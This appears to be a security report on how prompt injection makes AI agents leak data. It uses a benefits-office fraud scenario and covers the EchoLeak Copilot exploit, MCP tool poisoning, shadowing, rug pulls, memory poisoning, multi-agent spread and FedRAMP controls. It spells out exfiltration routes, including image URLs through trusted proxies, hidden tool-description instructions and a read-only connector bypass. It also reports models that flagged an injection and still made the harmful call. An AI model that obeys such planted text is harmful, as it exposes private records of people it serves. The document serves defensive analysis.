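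Suppose a fraudster files a claim and puts a payslip in the benefits office's upload folder. In small print on the payslip, styled as a notice from a payroll company, the fraudster asks the office to send the names and payment details of everyone else who has claimed after working for the same employer. The stated reason is that the company must rule out duplicate claims. A case worker then asks the agent to check the new claim.

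1. The agent opens the payslip, and the fraudster's text enters its context. The attack has now used the agent's exposure to text that an outsider can write.
2. The agent searches the payment records for the employer's name and gets a list of claimants. This step uses its access to private data.
3. The agent emails the list to the address on the payslip, using its ability to send data out.
4. The agent tells the case worker that the payslip is in order and the duplicate check is complete.

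No data leaves the office until step 3. If the agent had no email tool, the fraudster could rewrite the notice to ask the agent to confirm the details on the payroll company's website. The agent already visits websites to check employers, and it could send the list as part of a web address. The office therefore has to know every way the agent can send data out, including through tools that people don't usually think of as messaging tools.

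### The ways out

Two kinds of ordinary security software might detect a leak. A network monitor records which machines connect to which sites and how much data they send. A data-loss prevention tool searches outgoing messages and files for sensitive content, typically by looking for confidentiality labels or patterns such as Social Security numbers.

An agent can leak private data through its web requests, because it sends the website the full address of each page it fetches. An attacker who controls the site can have the agent add the data to the end of the address, then read it in the site's log. The page doesn't have to exist. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so a network monitor would see little more than a short visit to a website. A data-loss tool could read the address only if the office decrypts its web traffic for inspection. If the agent runs entirely on a cloud provider's servers,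 the request may never cross the office's own network.

A list of permitted sites limits where an agent can send data but may not prevent leaks. Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork can by default reach only certain domains, but Willison (2026) describes how the security company Prompt Armor extracted files through one of them, which belonged to Anthropic.

An agent with no web tool can still leak data by putting it in a web address in its answer. Microsoft (2025) explains that if the address belongs to an image, the user's browser requests it automatically to display the picture. With an ordinary link, the data leaves when the user clicks. In both cases the request comes from an employee's browser, so in network monitoring it would look like one of the thousands of images and pages that staff load every day. The attacker can also have the agent encode the data, which defeats a search for recognisable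 numbers. If the encoded data is in the site's name, it may appear as a strange entry in the log of domain look-ups.

Messages that an agent sends to its own user can leak data in the same way. Willison describes a 2026 case in which these messages could include external images, so data could leak when the user opened a message. The agent could also leak links for downloading files from OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage, without a login. A data-loss prevention tool that inspected the message would find only the link, not the file's contents.

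**Search queries.** An agent that searches the web writes its own queries, which may include details from whatever it has been reading. Microsoft says that Bing, which handles Copilot's web searches, operates separately from Microsoft 365 and under different data terms. Microsoft also promises to treat these queries as confidential and not to share them outside the company. A private detail in a query would therefore leave the office's approved environment, but an attacker would still need access to the queries or some further step to obtain it. A network monitor would see only an encrypted connection to a well-known search engine.

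A data-loss tool has its best chance of stopping a leak in email and chat, because it can usually read the whole message before it goes out. It might stop the fraudster's list if the list contained a column of bank account numbers. But the benefits office sends personal details to applicants all day, so a strict rule would block much of its ordinary mail. A single home address follows no distinctive pattern, and the network monitor would record normal traffic from the office's own mail server.

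**Shared files.** The agent can write data to a place where the attacker can collect it later. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. It let an agent read public comments, open private projects and publish proposed changes, so one tool supplied all three conditions. In an office, the agent might save the data to a folder shared with applicants. The monitor would record an internal file being saved and later an ordinary download, with nothing to connect the two. A data-loss tool that scans shared folders might find the file before the attacker does.

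Whoever runs a third-party tool receives the arguments that the agent passes to it. An employer-checking service might need only a company's name, but if it also accepts notes, the agent can put an applicant's income in them. The network monitor would show only an encrypted call to an approved supplier. The case worker might see only that the agent had used the employer check, because many programs don't display the arguments.

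### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailbox, files, internal sites and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found that an outsider could extract data from it by sending an employee one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) notes that Copilot couldn't send email on its own at the time, so the researchers used the employee's browser to get the data out.

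*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the finders' own account of the vulnerability. The attacker could send the email from any address. The email was long and had many sections, each with a heading on a topic staff often ask about, such as leave or joining the company. The same instructions appeared under every heading, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve part of the email when the employee asked an ordinary question.

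When an employee asked Copilot something that brought up the attacker's email, the email's text entered Copilot's context along with internal material. Following the email's instructions, Copilot picked out the most sensitive information in its context and put it in the address of an image in its answer. The browser then requested the image, and the data went with the request. Researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

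Four safeguards should have prevented this:

| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep hostile instructions away from the model | The email seemed to address its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Link and image filter | Remove outside addresses from Copilot's answers | It missed an alternative way of writing them |
| Content security policy | Let the browser load images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch any address passed to it |
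| Source references | Show the employee which documents an answer used | The email asked its reader not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons |

The researchers found the Teams service last. The first version of their attack used a link that the employee had to click. They then switched to an image, but the browser blocked it because it came from an unapproved site. A SharePoint service could pass on the request, but only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The Teams service could pass it on without an invitation. A network monitor at the victim's organisation would have recorded a browser connecting to Teams, which is ordinary office traffic.

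The attack could have exposed anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any documents it had retrieved. Microsoft started work on a fix in the spring and completed it on its own servers in May 2025. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, and Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. Customers didn't have to do anything, and according to Ravia, probably no setting would have protected them beforehand. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported that Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the attack.

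Microsoft has published little about what it changed. Reddy and Gujral, who worked entirely from public material, write that Copilot now strips the alternative links and embedded images from outside content. Nobody is known to have stolen data through EchoLeak, and Willison lists more than a dozen products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023, in which researchers had already demonstrated leaks of this general kind. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate the case when they call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to cause real data theft from a product in use. Ravia makes the narrower and more plausible claim that it was the first such attack on a major AI product to need no particular action from the user.

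Other researchers later found new ways for data to leave Copilot. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes flaws, reported in 2025 and since fixed, that let data out through a preview of web content. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, from the Thai government security team ThaiCERT, covers another flaw from June 2026, also fixed. After one click on a link, Copilot could search the user's data and add it to outgoing requests. ThaiCERT advised administrators to check for abnormal connections to Bing's image servers, so the data may again have left through a trusted Microsoft service.

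### Were government versions affected?

At least one government version was on sale while the flaw was unfixed. *Microsoft 365 Copilot GCC generally available starting December 13th* (Narloch, 2024) announced Copilot for Microsoft's Government Community Cloud (GCC), which serves civilian agencies as well as state and local governments. This version could search a user's mail, files and chats, and it went on sale about five months before Microsoft completed the fix. The version for GCC High, a more restricted cloud, arrived in December 2025, and Microsoft expected the Defense Department's version no earlier than summer 2025, so neither was available before the fix.

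Whether EchoLeak worked in GCC is not public. Microsoft lists the affected product only as "Microsoft 365 Copilot" in the official record, reproduced in GCVE (2025), and doesn't distinguish between commercial and government versions. GCC had web search off by default, but this alone wouldn't have stopped the attack, because the data left through an image in the browser, not through a search.

The list of approved image sites that Ravia published includes a storage address under ic.gov, the domain of the US intelligence agencies. This is a small hint that Microsoft may have used the same list in several clouds, and that GCC may have had the same gap. But the filters and the Teams service could have differed in GCC, and only Microsoft can confirm whether the gap existed there.

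### How often agents leak data through a web tool

EchoLeak was a demonstration, so it gives no success rate. It also ran on GPT-4, and Microsoft has since moved Copilot in its government clouds to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) measured a simpler version of the attack on 28 models.

In one experiment, an AI agent could fetch text from websites and search an internal knowledge base that held a secret about a fictional Project Alpha. The user asked it to summarise a blog post about artificial intelligence. White text on the post's white background told the agent to look up the secret, add it to a web address and request that address. An attack succeeded if the secret reached the researchers' server. The researchers used 89 attack texts, each in its original form and in 11 altered versions, such as a Hindi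 translation or one with invisible characters, for a total of 1,068 attacks per model.

| Model | Attacks that leaked the secret |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 72.4% |
| Mercury | 29.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 nano and four others | 0% |

More than half of the models leaked the secret in fewer than 2% of attacks. Model size made no clear difference. The 70-billion-parameter version of Hermes 4 leaked in 6.0% of attacks and the 405-billion-parameter version in 0.1%, but Llama 4 Maverick, which is about as large as the bigger Hermes model, leaked in 10.1%. Rall and colleagues credit OpenAI's good results to training its models to rank the operator's instructions above text from tools. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

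The original attack texts had a success rate of just over 12% across all models, higher than that of the altered ones. Several of the most effective originals had been public since 2023. Disguising an attack text mainly helps it get past a filter, which this agent didn't have.

These figures could be too high or too low for a real office. The researchers sent the agent straight to the hostile page, whereas a real attacker would first have to get the agent to visit it. But they also tried each text only once and didn't adapt it to the model. Among the smaller models that scored 0%, some may have ignored the instructions and others may have been unable to carry out all the steps. The study reports no test of whether each model could carry out the same steps when its own user asked.

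All 28 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the leading developers have since replaced theirs, so the percentages are out of date as a guide to which product to buy. The wide gap between models is more useful, because it means an office could greatly change its risk by switching models, without changing any tools or permissions.

### Personal details in tool arguments

In EchoLeak and in the experiment by Rall and colleagues, the agent sent data to a place it had no reason to contact. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a less obvious leak, in which the agent does its normal task with the normal tool but includes details it shouldn't pass on.

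Each model had to prepare a tool call for a neutral product offer. Its context included an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, which it was allowed to see but not to use for this purpose. Most sessions also included a memo in which the attacker claimed that the details were mandatory for a compliance review or something similar. The researchers varied the pressure in the memo and the strictness of the privacy rule in the prompt. Five models each completed 24 sessions, and a session counted as a leak if any of the four details appeared in the tool call's arguments.

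Half of the 120 sessions leaked. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 75.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a leaking session gave away 3.25 of the four details on average. When the prompt contained a privacy rule, 40 of 90 sessions still leaked. Splitting the results by developer shows how much the wording of the rule mattered:

| Privacy rule in the prompt | Leaks, two DeepSeek models | Leaks, three Claude models |
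|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 12 | 8 of 18 |
| Use as little data as possible | 9 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| Do not send these four details | 5 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| Do not send them for this purpose or to this destination, whatever a memo claims | 0 of 12 | 8 of 18 |

Stricter wording eliminated the leaks from the DeepSeek models and made almost no difference to the Claude models. An operator who tests a privacy rule on one model could easily be wrong about how well it will work on another.

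The study measured what the models proposed to send. The researchers captured each call on their own machine and didn't run it, so no data reached an outside service. Even in a real system, an attacker would gain only if they operated the tool or could see what it received. The experiment used a single task, with a form that had fields for the forbidden details, and tested each combination of memo and rule once per model.

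A sixth of the sessions had no memo, only the empty slots, and the paper doesn't break down the leaks by level of pressure, so it can't show how much the attacker's memo added to the models' tendency to fill in a form. Claude Haiku's low leak rate is partly an artefact, because the researchers could extract arguments from only 14 of its 24 responses and counted the other ten as free of leaks. It leaked in five of the 14, or 36%. Newer Claude models have since replaced the three in the study, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

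The researchers also searched the models' accompanying text for signs that a model had noticed the prohibition and decided to make an exception. Claude Sonnet 4.6's text often showed such signs. The DeepSeek models' text never did, although they leaked data in 26 sessions, so a case worker who read only their text and not the arguments of the tool call would have had no warning.

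## How connected tools, memory and other agents add routes of attack

### Counting the paths

Every combination of an outside source, a private store and an outward channel is a possible leak path. If an agent reads $s$ sources that outsiders can write to, and has access to $d$ sensitive stores and $e$ outward channels, the number of paths is

$$N = s \times d \times e.$$

The benefits office's agent has three such sources, four stores and two channels, so it has $3 \times 4 \times 2 = 24$ paths. The payslip attack used one of them, from the upload folder through the payment records to email.

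Suppose the office connects a text-message service so that applicants can ask questions by phone. Applicants can write to it and the agent can reply through it, so the connector adds both a source and a channel. This doubles the count to $4 \times 4 \times 3 = 48$. If the agent could also search everyone's past messages, the service would add a fifth store, and the count would be $4 \times 5 \times 3 = 60$.

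The number of attack paths a new connection adds depends on what the agent already has. If the agent has 24 paths, a new source adds 8, a new store adds 6 and a new channel adds 12. A channel adds the most because the office has fewer channels than sources or stores.

The count works better as a checklist than as a measure of risk, because the paths are not equally likely or equally harmful. Anyone can email the office, but an attacker who relies on a web page has to get the agent to visit it. A leak of the internal guidance would matter far less than a leak of the payment records. Permissions also close some paths. If the text-message tool could send only a standard appointment reminder, it would add a source but no useful channel, and the count would fall from 48 to 32. The count also leaves out harm that involves no leak, such as a changed bank account number.

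### How the Model Context Protocol connects a tool

Developers used to write separate code to connect each agent to each tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a common standard that makes most of this code unnecessary. A tool's maker publishes it through an MCP server, a program that any compatible agent can use. Some servers run on the maker's machines and others on the user's computer. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that tens of thousands of servers appeared within a year. The MCP project's July release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits.

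If the benefits office connected an outside service for checking employers, the exchange would go like this:

1. The agent's software asks the server for a list of its tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and the arguments that the tool accepts.
2. The software puts all of this into the context, next to the descriptions from every other connected server.
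3. The model compares the case worker's request with the descriptions, picks a tool and writes a call.
4. The software sends the call to the server. The server returns a result, usually as text, and the software adds it to the context.

The model doesn't normally see the server's code, so it has to rely on the description to know what a tool does. The server's owner writes that description, and in the notation from before it is a further input to every call. With $D$ for all the descriptions together,

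$$C_{t+1} = M(T, D, (C_1, O_1), \dots, (C_t, O_t)).$$

An altered $D$ is present before the first call of every run, whatever the user has asked for, whereas an altered result affects only later calls in the same run.

The specification section *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. A server can also label its tools, for example to mark one as destructive. In a March post, Model Context Protocol (2026) discussed new labels for tools that read untrusted text and tools that can send data out. If these labels were reliable, an operator's software could use them to count the leak paths. But the server's owner writes the labels, and under the specification, agent software must distrust them unless the server is trusted. Many tools also lack the existing labels. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*,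 Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from a registry of 24,135 and found that 58.8% of their tools omitted the optional safety labels.

### Hostile text in tool descriptions

Hostile text can arrive in a tool's result even if the server's owner is honest. For example, a mailbox server returns whatever an applicant wrote. To change a tool's description, however, an attacker normally has to publish a server that the office installs or take over one it already uses. This is harder than sending an email, but it gives the attacker a more lasting foothold.

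Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named this attack "tool poisoning". The company, which develops security tools for agents, demonstrated it on the coding agent Cursor with a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description told the model to read a configuration file and a private login key on the user's computer, pass them to the tool in an extra argument, and not tell the user. The agent complied. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its approval window hid most of the arguments, including the key.

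In a second demonstration, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and to a malicious server with the same kind of adding tool. This time, the adding tool's description falsely claimed that the email tool had to send all messages to a particular address for technical reasons. When the user asked the agent to email someone else, it sent the message to the attacker without ever using the adding tool. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing, and it means that an office can't judge a connector only by the data it passes to that connector. A harmless-looking employer check with no access to anything could redirect mail the agent sends through the office's own mail tool.

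Both demonstrations were single cases. Wang and colleagues then built a benchmark from 45 real MCP servers and 353 of their tools. They wrote 1,348 test cases, each pairing an ordinary request with a poisoned description, and ran them on 20 model configurations. An attack succeeded if the model called one of the legitimate tools to follow the instructions in the poisoned description. The average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3% of cases.

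Attacks that changed an argument in a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded 46.7% of the time. Attacks that made the model call an unrelated tool succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user asked for the poisoned tool's supposed function and 26.7% when another request triggered them. This fits the earlier point that data-flow attacks are harder to stop.

Wang and colleagues also took hostile texts from a benchmark of poisoned tool results and put them in tool descriptions. On one small model, these texts succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the team's own texts. They suggest that an instruction in a result works partly because it is the most recent text in the context, while a description has to explain when and why the instruction applies. If so, an agent's score on one kind of test is a poor guide to its score on the other.

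The attacks succeeded against Qwen3-8B, a small model, 14.0% of the time with its step-by-step reasoning switched off and 41.8% with it on. Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often easier to attack this way because they follow instructions better, but newer measurements don't support that as a general rule.

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested 18 models in July 2026 with 45 attack scenarios. They ran each model through 11 agent frameworks, which are the software kits that developers use to build the agent loop, and once more with no framework. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the valid tests, but the models differed enormously:

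| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 28.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models did much better than its older ones. Mistral's newer model did worse, going from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for its successor. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is the effort each developer puts into alignment, though they didn't test this. Claude Sonnet 5 failed only ten times, but in four of those it identified the text as a prompt injection and still made the harmful call.

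Unlike Wang and colleagues, Shaikh and Montaruli executed the tool calls, with a planted secret and their own server to receive it. The secret reached that server in 255 tests, or 2.8% of the valid ones. In most of the other successes, the agent made a harmful call but no data arrived. The 2.8% probably underestimates what a real attacker would get, because about half of all successes were calls to a tool on the malicious server, which the researchers had built to return a dummy answer. The 22.9% may also be too low, because the attack texts were fixed and didn't adapt to the model.

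The frameworks made almost no difference to how often attacks succeeded. None examined descriptions before passing them to the model, and nine of the 12 set-ups had overall success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Shaikh and Montaruli reported the problem to four organisations in five disclosures, and the organisations rejected all five. A simple scanner they wrote to detect suspicious wording caught 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly rejected 7.2% of harmless descriptions.

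The number of servers in use that contain poisoned descriptions is much less certain. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports scans of MCP servers on the open internet in July 2026, which flagged tool poisoning on 47 of the 414 servers audited (11%). A flag does not prove that the owner meant harm or that any agent acted on the text.

### When an approved tool changes

An office that reads every tool description before connecting a server is still exposed, because the server's owner can change the descriptions later. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull. The specification allows a server's list of tools to change and recommends that the server notify any agent software that has requested updates. The notice is meant to keep the list current. It does not show whether a change is safe, and a malicious server may not send it.

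Users may not learn that a tool's definition has changed. *MCP-38* (2026), a classification of threats to MCP, reported in March that current agent software did not alert users to such changes. Shaikh and Montaruli later found no framework that compared a new tool list with the previous one.

Invariant Labs recommends that the agent's software store a fingerprint (a short code computed from the text) of each tool description at approval, and refuse the tool if the description no longer matches it. This would catch a rewritten description, but *MCP-38* lists several changes that it would miss because they leave the description as the office approved it. The owner can alter the code behind the tool or send requests to a different machine. An attacker can also compromise a software package the server depends on, without the owner knowing. Nor does a fingerprint protect against hostile text in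 a tool's results, which are supposed to change from one call to the next.

### A database connector that was not read-only

The path count is only as accurate as the operator's knowledge of what each tool can do. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* describes a case in which that knowledge was wrong. TrendAI belongs to Trend Micro, which sells protection against such attacks, and the company did the research on systems it set up itself.

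The agent in the test handled support tickets for a software company. It read tickets from a database and replied in a comments table that customers could see. The same database held login tokens and other credentials that the agent's account could read but customers could not. The agent connected to the database through a popular MCP server advertised as read-only, so in theory it could read the tokens but not write them anywhere.

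To enforce the promised read-only access, the server opened a read-only session in the database before passing on each query. But it passed on the full text of the query, and the database accepted several commands at once, so a query could close the read-only session and start an unrestricted one. The attacker filed a support ticket that appeared to describe an internal procedure. The agent read it, looked up the tokens, and used the flaw to write them into the ticket's comments, where the attacker could collect them.

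Datadog Security Labs had disclosed this flaw in August 2025, a month after the server's developers stopped supporting it. A packaged copy stayed on Docker Hub, a site for distributing software, where it had more than 100,000 downloads. TrendAI reported it to Docker on 28 January 2026. Docker confirmed the problem two days later and then removed the package.

This is good evidence that an old bug can become more dangerous when an agent uses the software that contains it. Few employees would type the necessary commands into a query tool by accident, but an agent may do so after reading instructions in a ticket. The set-up is a little artificial, though, because TrendAI doesn't explain how the agent was supposed to post its normal replies through a read-only connector. An agent with an ordinary tool for posting comments could have leaked the tokens without any bug.

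In a second test, a ticket led an agent running on GPT-4o to encrypt every customer's email address with a password the attacker had chosen. The agent had permission to change records. No data left the database, so a count of leak paths would not include this attack, but customers could no longer log in by email or reset their passwords. The researchers needed seven versions of the ticket to get one that worked reliably, and ChatGPT helped them write it.

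Trend Micro also describes 2,600 automated tests on 13 models, in which a passport image with hidden instructions made an agent reveal other customers' records. The tests were designed to find the most effective attack texts, so they don't show how often an ordinary attempt would succeed. The company's marketing claims much more than this evidence supports. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park tells readers that their agent "is already compromised" and that the flawed database package ended up in countless live systems. Neither article names a real victim, and a download count can't show how many copies were used with an agent.

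### Memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or facts from earlier tasks. When a new request arrives, the software searches these notes and adds the relevant ones to the context. An injection that gets into the notes can therefore affect the agent long after the session when it was first read. Greshake and colleagues' 2023 test application read its notes only when asked, but newer agents often retrieve them automatically.

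Suppose an applicant's email to the benefits office says that a particular housing adviser is the office's usual contact for urgent moves, and gives an address. The agent saves this as a useful fact. A month later, a different case worker asks the agent to send a family's file to the right person for an urgent move, and it finds the adviser's address in its notes. The email may be gone by then. The case worker has no reason to connect the note with the applicant, and a filter that examines only the new request can't detect the connection.

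The damage depends on who shares the memory. If each case worker's agent keeps separate notes, the false contact affects only the worker who handled the email, but it can affect everyone if the whole office shares one set of notes so that the agent can learn local practice.

Memory also undermines the rule of thumb that an agent should have fewer privileges while it processes an outsider's text. When the agent retrieves the false contact from memory, it looks like the office's own note. The rule would work only if the software labeled each note with its source and kept the label attached.

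An attack of this kind has to get through several stages, and studies often report different ones. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) measures separately how often hostile text gets written to memory and how often an entry, once written, influences a later session. Let $w$ be the chance that the agent saves the text, $r$ the chance that the software retrieves it for a related request, and $u$ the chance that the agent then acts on it. If the chances are independent and nobody deletes the entry, the probability of at least one harmful act in $n$ related requests is

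$$P = w\,\bigl(1 - (1 - ru)^n\bigr).$$

With $w = 0.2$, $r = 0.9$ and $u = 0.3$, the probability is about 5% after one related request and 19% after ten. It cannot exceed $w$, so an office can prevent all the later effects by preventing the first write. But a test that tries only one later request can greatly understate the risk from an entry that stays in memory for months.

The value of 0.9 for retrieval is realistic. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested memory poisoning on models including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. When a poisoned entry was meant to change how the model behaved, a separate memory manager retrieved it for 90–95% of later requests on a related subject and 3–8% of unrelated ones. An attacker who knows what the office routinely handles can therefore write an entry that is retrieved often, and a random check with an unrelated question would probably miss it. Memories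 that required the agent to take an action were harder to plant than memories that changed its preferences.

Injected instructions don't seem to stop working just because time passes. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) gave two agents up to five harmless tasks between the injection and the request that triggered it. The success rate varied between scenarios but did not steadily fall, and in several it was still high after all five tasks. Five tasks is much less than a day's work, so these results don't show what happens over weeks.

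Some of the most alarming figures come from tests in conditions that favour the attacker. Chu cites MINJA, an attack that uses only ordinary queries and got its text into memory 98.2% of the time. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) says the original tests mostly used idealised or controlled settings. Shaikh and Montaruli counted harmful tool calls instead of successful writes to memory, and their memory-poisoning scenarios succeeded 11.5% of the time. The two figures measure different stages of an attack, so they don't contradict each other, but the rate of harmful tool calls is closer to what an office would want to know.

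### Agents that work for other agents

An office might try to protect itself by dividing the work between two agents. An intake agent reads everything that outsiders send but has no access to records and can't send anything out. A casework agent has the records and the email tool but sees applicants' messages only as summaries written by the intake agent.

| Agent | Outside sources | Private stores | Outward channels | Leak paths |
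|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent alone | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Casework agent alone | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Both, joined by free-text summaries | 3 | 4 | 2 | 24 |

Each agent looks safe on its own, but the summary gives an attacker a route from the intake agent to the casework agent. If the fraudster's payslip says that a payroll company needs a list of claimants, and the intake agent accepts this, the summary may report it as a task for the casework agent. The casework agent has good reason to trust the summary, because it comes from another agent in the same office and no longer contains the payslip's original wording. The attack can therefore reach the payment records through the casework agent, even though the intake agent has no permission to open them.

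Dividing the work between agents helps if the office limits what they can send each other. An intake agent that could send only the date and amount on a payslip, in fixed fields, would have little room to pass on an instruction. It could still pass on false information, such as a wrong amount.

In a larger system, an agent may hand parts of a task to several others, which work in parallel and share what they find. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, warns that injected text can enter one agent's memory, spread to other agents and reappear in later decisions. It adds that people can't realistically review every output when agents work in parallel and influence each other.

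There is less measured evidence on how attacks spread between agents than on poisoned tools. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated a self-forwarding email but reported no success rate. In tests by Shaikh and Montaruli, scenarios that relied on one agent passing text to another succeeded in 16 of 120 cases, or 13.3%. This shows that current models can fail this way, but we can't infer much from 120 cases about how the risk grows with longer chains. Chu sorted 116 papers on agent security by the part of the system they studied and how slowly the attack worked. Only 6.3% of the resulting entries concerned slow or dormant attacks on groups of agents, their suppliers or their oversight.

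### Where the components come from

Installing a connector also means relying on the people who wrote it, the packages it uses and whoever runs it. Ordinary software has the same problem, but a compromised connector can feed harmful text to the model as well as run harmful code.

An attacker can get an agent to use a malicious tool by giving it a name similar to that of a legitimate one. MCP doesn't require a central register of tool names, and its specification calls for names to be unique only within one server. Two servers can therefore each offer a tool called "search", and the servers themselves may have the same name. The specification recommends that the agent's software tell such tools apart, for instance by adding a server label to the front of each tool's name.

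In 14 of the 45 scenarios that Shaikh and Montaruli ran, the malicious server reused the name of a legitimate tool. One framework, Pydantic AI, refused to register two tools with the same name. This stopped these attacks before anything reached the model and helped cut the overall attack success rate against the framework to 16.6%. The developers apparently added the check to prevent errors, not attacks, and it would not block a malicious tool whose name differed by one letter.

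In Afsar's random sample of 400 servers, no two authors had published nearly identical tool descriptions, so wholesale copying is probably not routine. But a sample of that size would rarely include both a popular tool and its imitation, and an imitator can easily write a new description.

**Packages that load at run time.** Developers often distribute MCP servers as packages, and the agent's computer may download the latest version each time it starts the server. An office can therefore end up running a version it never tested. The connecting software can also have flaws. *MCPSecBench* (2025) used a real one, CVE-2025-6514, in mcp-remote, a program that links agents to remote servers. A malicious server could use the flaw to run commands on any computer that connected to it. Because this was a conventional software flaw, even a model that resisted every injection would have given no protection.

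If an outside company runs the connector, the office cannot lock it to one version. The company can change the code at any time, and so can anyone who breaks into its systems. Its servers may also be outside the boundary that the office's security approval covers. Some developers now send their customers to directories of vetted tools, according to the Frontier Model Forum, although customers can usually still add their own. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, reports that data leaks have already occurred in systems that use MCP and other agent software.

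## What a cloud security approval checks, and what it leaves open

### A stolen password and a hijacked agent

A fraudster who wants the benefits office's payment records could break in by traditional means, such as tricking a case worker into revealing a password, exploiting an unpatched server, or getting malware onto a laptop. Security staff know what to look for. A stolen password often shows up as a login from an unfamiliar device, a routine scan can find the unpatched server, and malware usually changes files or contacts an unknown machine.

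An injected agent may leave none of these traces. It logs in with its own valid credentials and runs unmodified software. Its account has permission for every tool call, and any data that leaves can travel over an encrypted connection to an address that the office allows. The only abnormal part of the attack is that a passage in someone's letter prompted the calls.

Security staff might still notice an attack by its scale. If checking a payslip normally involves one claimant's records, a run that opens the records of 300 is suspicious. But someone who wants a former partner's address needs only one file, and opening one file is normal for the agent.

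In the procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors, an organisation reviews its agent's permissions only once, at deployment, and other agents gradually come to rely on the agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and gains the agent's access. Logs that look legitimate can hide the attacker's activity. The guidance also warns that detection software typically learns what normal behaviour looks like, so it may miss an attacker who acts under a trusted identity.

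This scenario begins with a conventional break-in, so investigators could eventually find the compromised tool. If the attacker had used only injected text, no tool would be compromised, and investigators would have to find one odd invoice among thousands.

### What the standard controls catch

FedRAMP's requirements draw on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* reproduces many of these controls and fills in the details that NIST leaves open. The table applies six groups of these controls to the benefits office's agent.

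| Controls | What they stop | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | The agent can't open records or use tools that its account lacks. With a read-only account, it couldn't change a bank account number whatever an email told it. | The agent's job requires access to every case file, so opening the wrong one passes the check. |
| Audit | Logs let investigators reconstruct what the agent did. Regular review can reveal unusual volumes or times. | One wrong file looks like ordinary work. A log of accounts and actions doesn't show which passage led to a call. |
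| Boundary protection | Network rules block requests to unapproved sites and close connections that the agent doesn't need. | Email is an approved channel, and an approved site may pass data on, as one did in EchoLeak. Hostile text comes in as normal mail. |
| Input validation | Software can reject malformed files and database commands typed into a form. Fixed fields for dates and amounts leave little room for instructions. | A letter is supposed to contain free text, so a hostile letter can be perfectly valid input. |
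| Supply chain | Vetting can catch an abandoned or vulnerable connector before the office installs it. Monitoring can catch flaws that come to light later. | An honest, fully patched mailbox connector still delivers the attacker's email. |
| Incident response | Staff can suspend the agent, revoke its credentials, warn the people affected and look for similar cases. | Someone has to notice first, and nobody can reliably recall an email. A planted note may survive in the agent's memory after a restart. |

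One access control, AC-6(8), comes close to the textbook remedy for a confused deputy. It prevents software from running with more privileges than the person using it, and FedRAMP applies it to all software except programs that the provider explicitly documents. If each case worker could open only the files of 50 families, an agent that followed this control could expose at most those families' files when working for that person. This would be a big improvement for an office whose agent can open everything. But the control limits the agent to the case worker's privileges, not those of the stranger whose email it is reading, so the agent can still open the woman's file if the case worker can.

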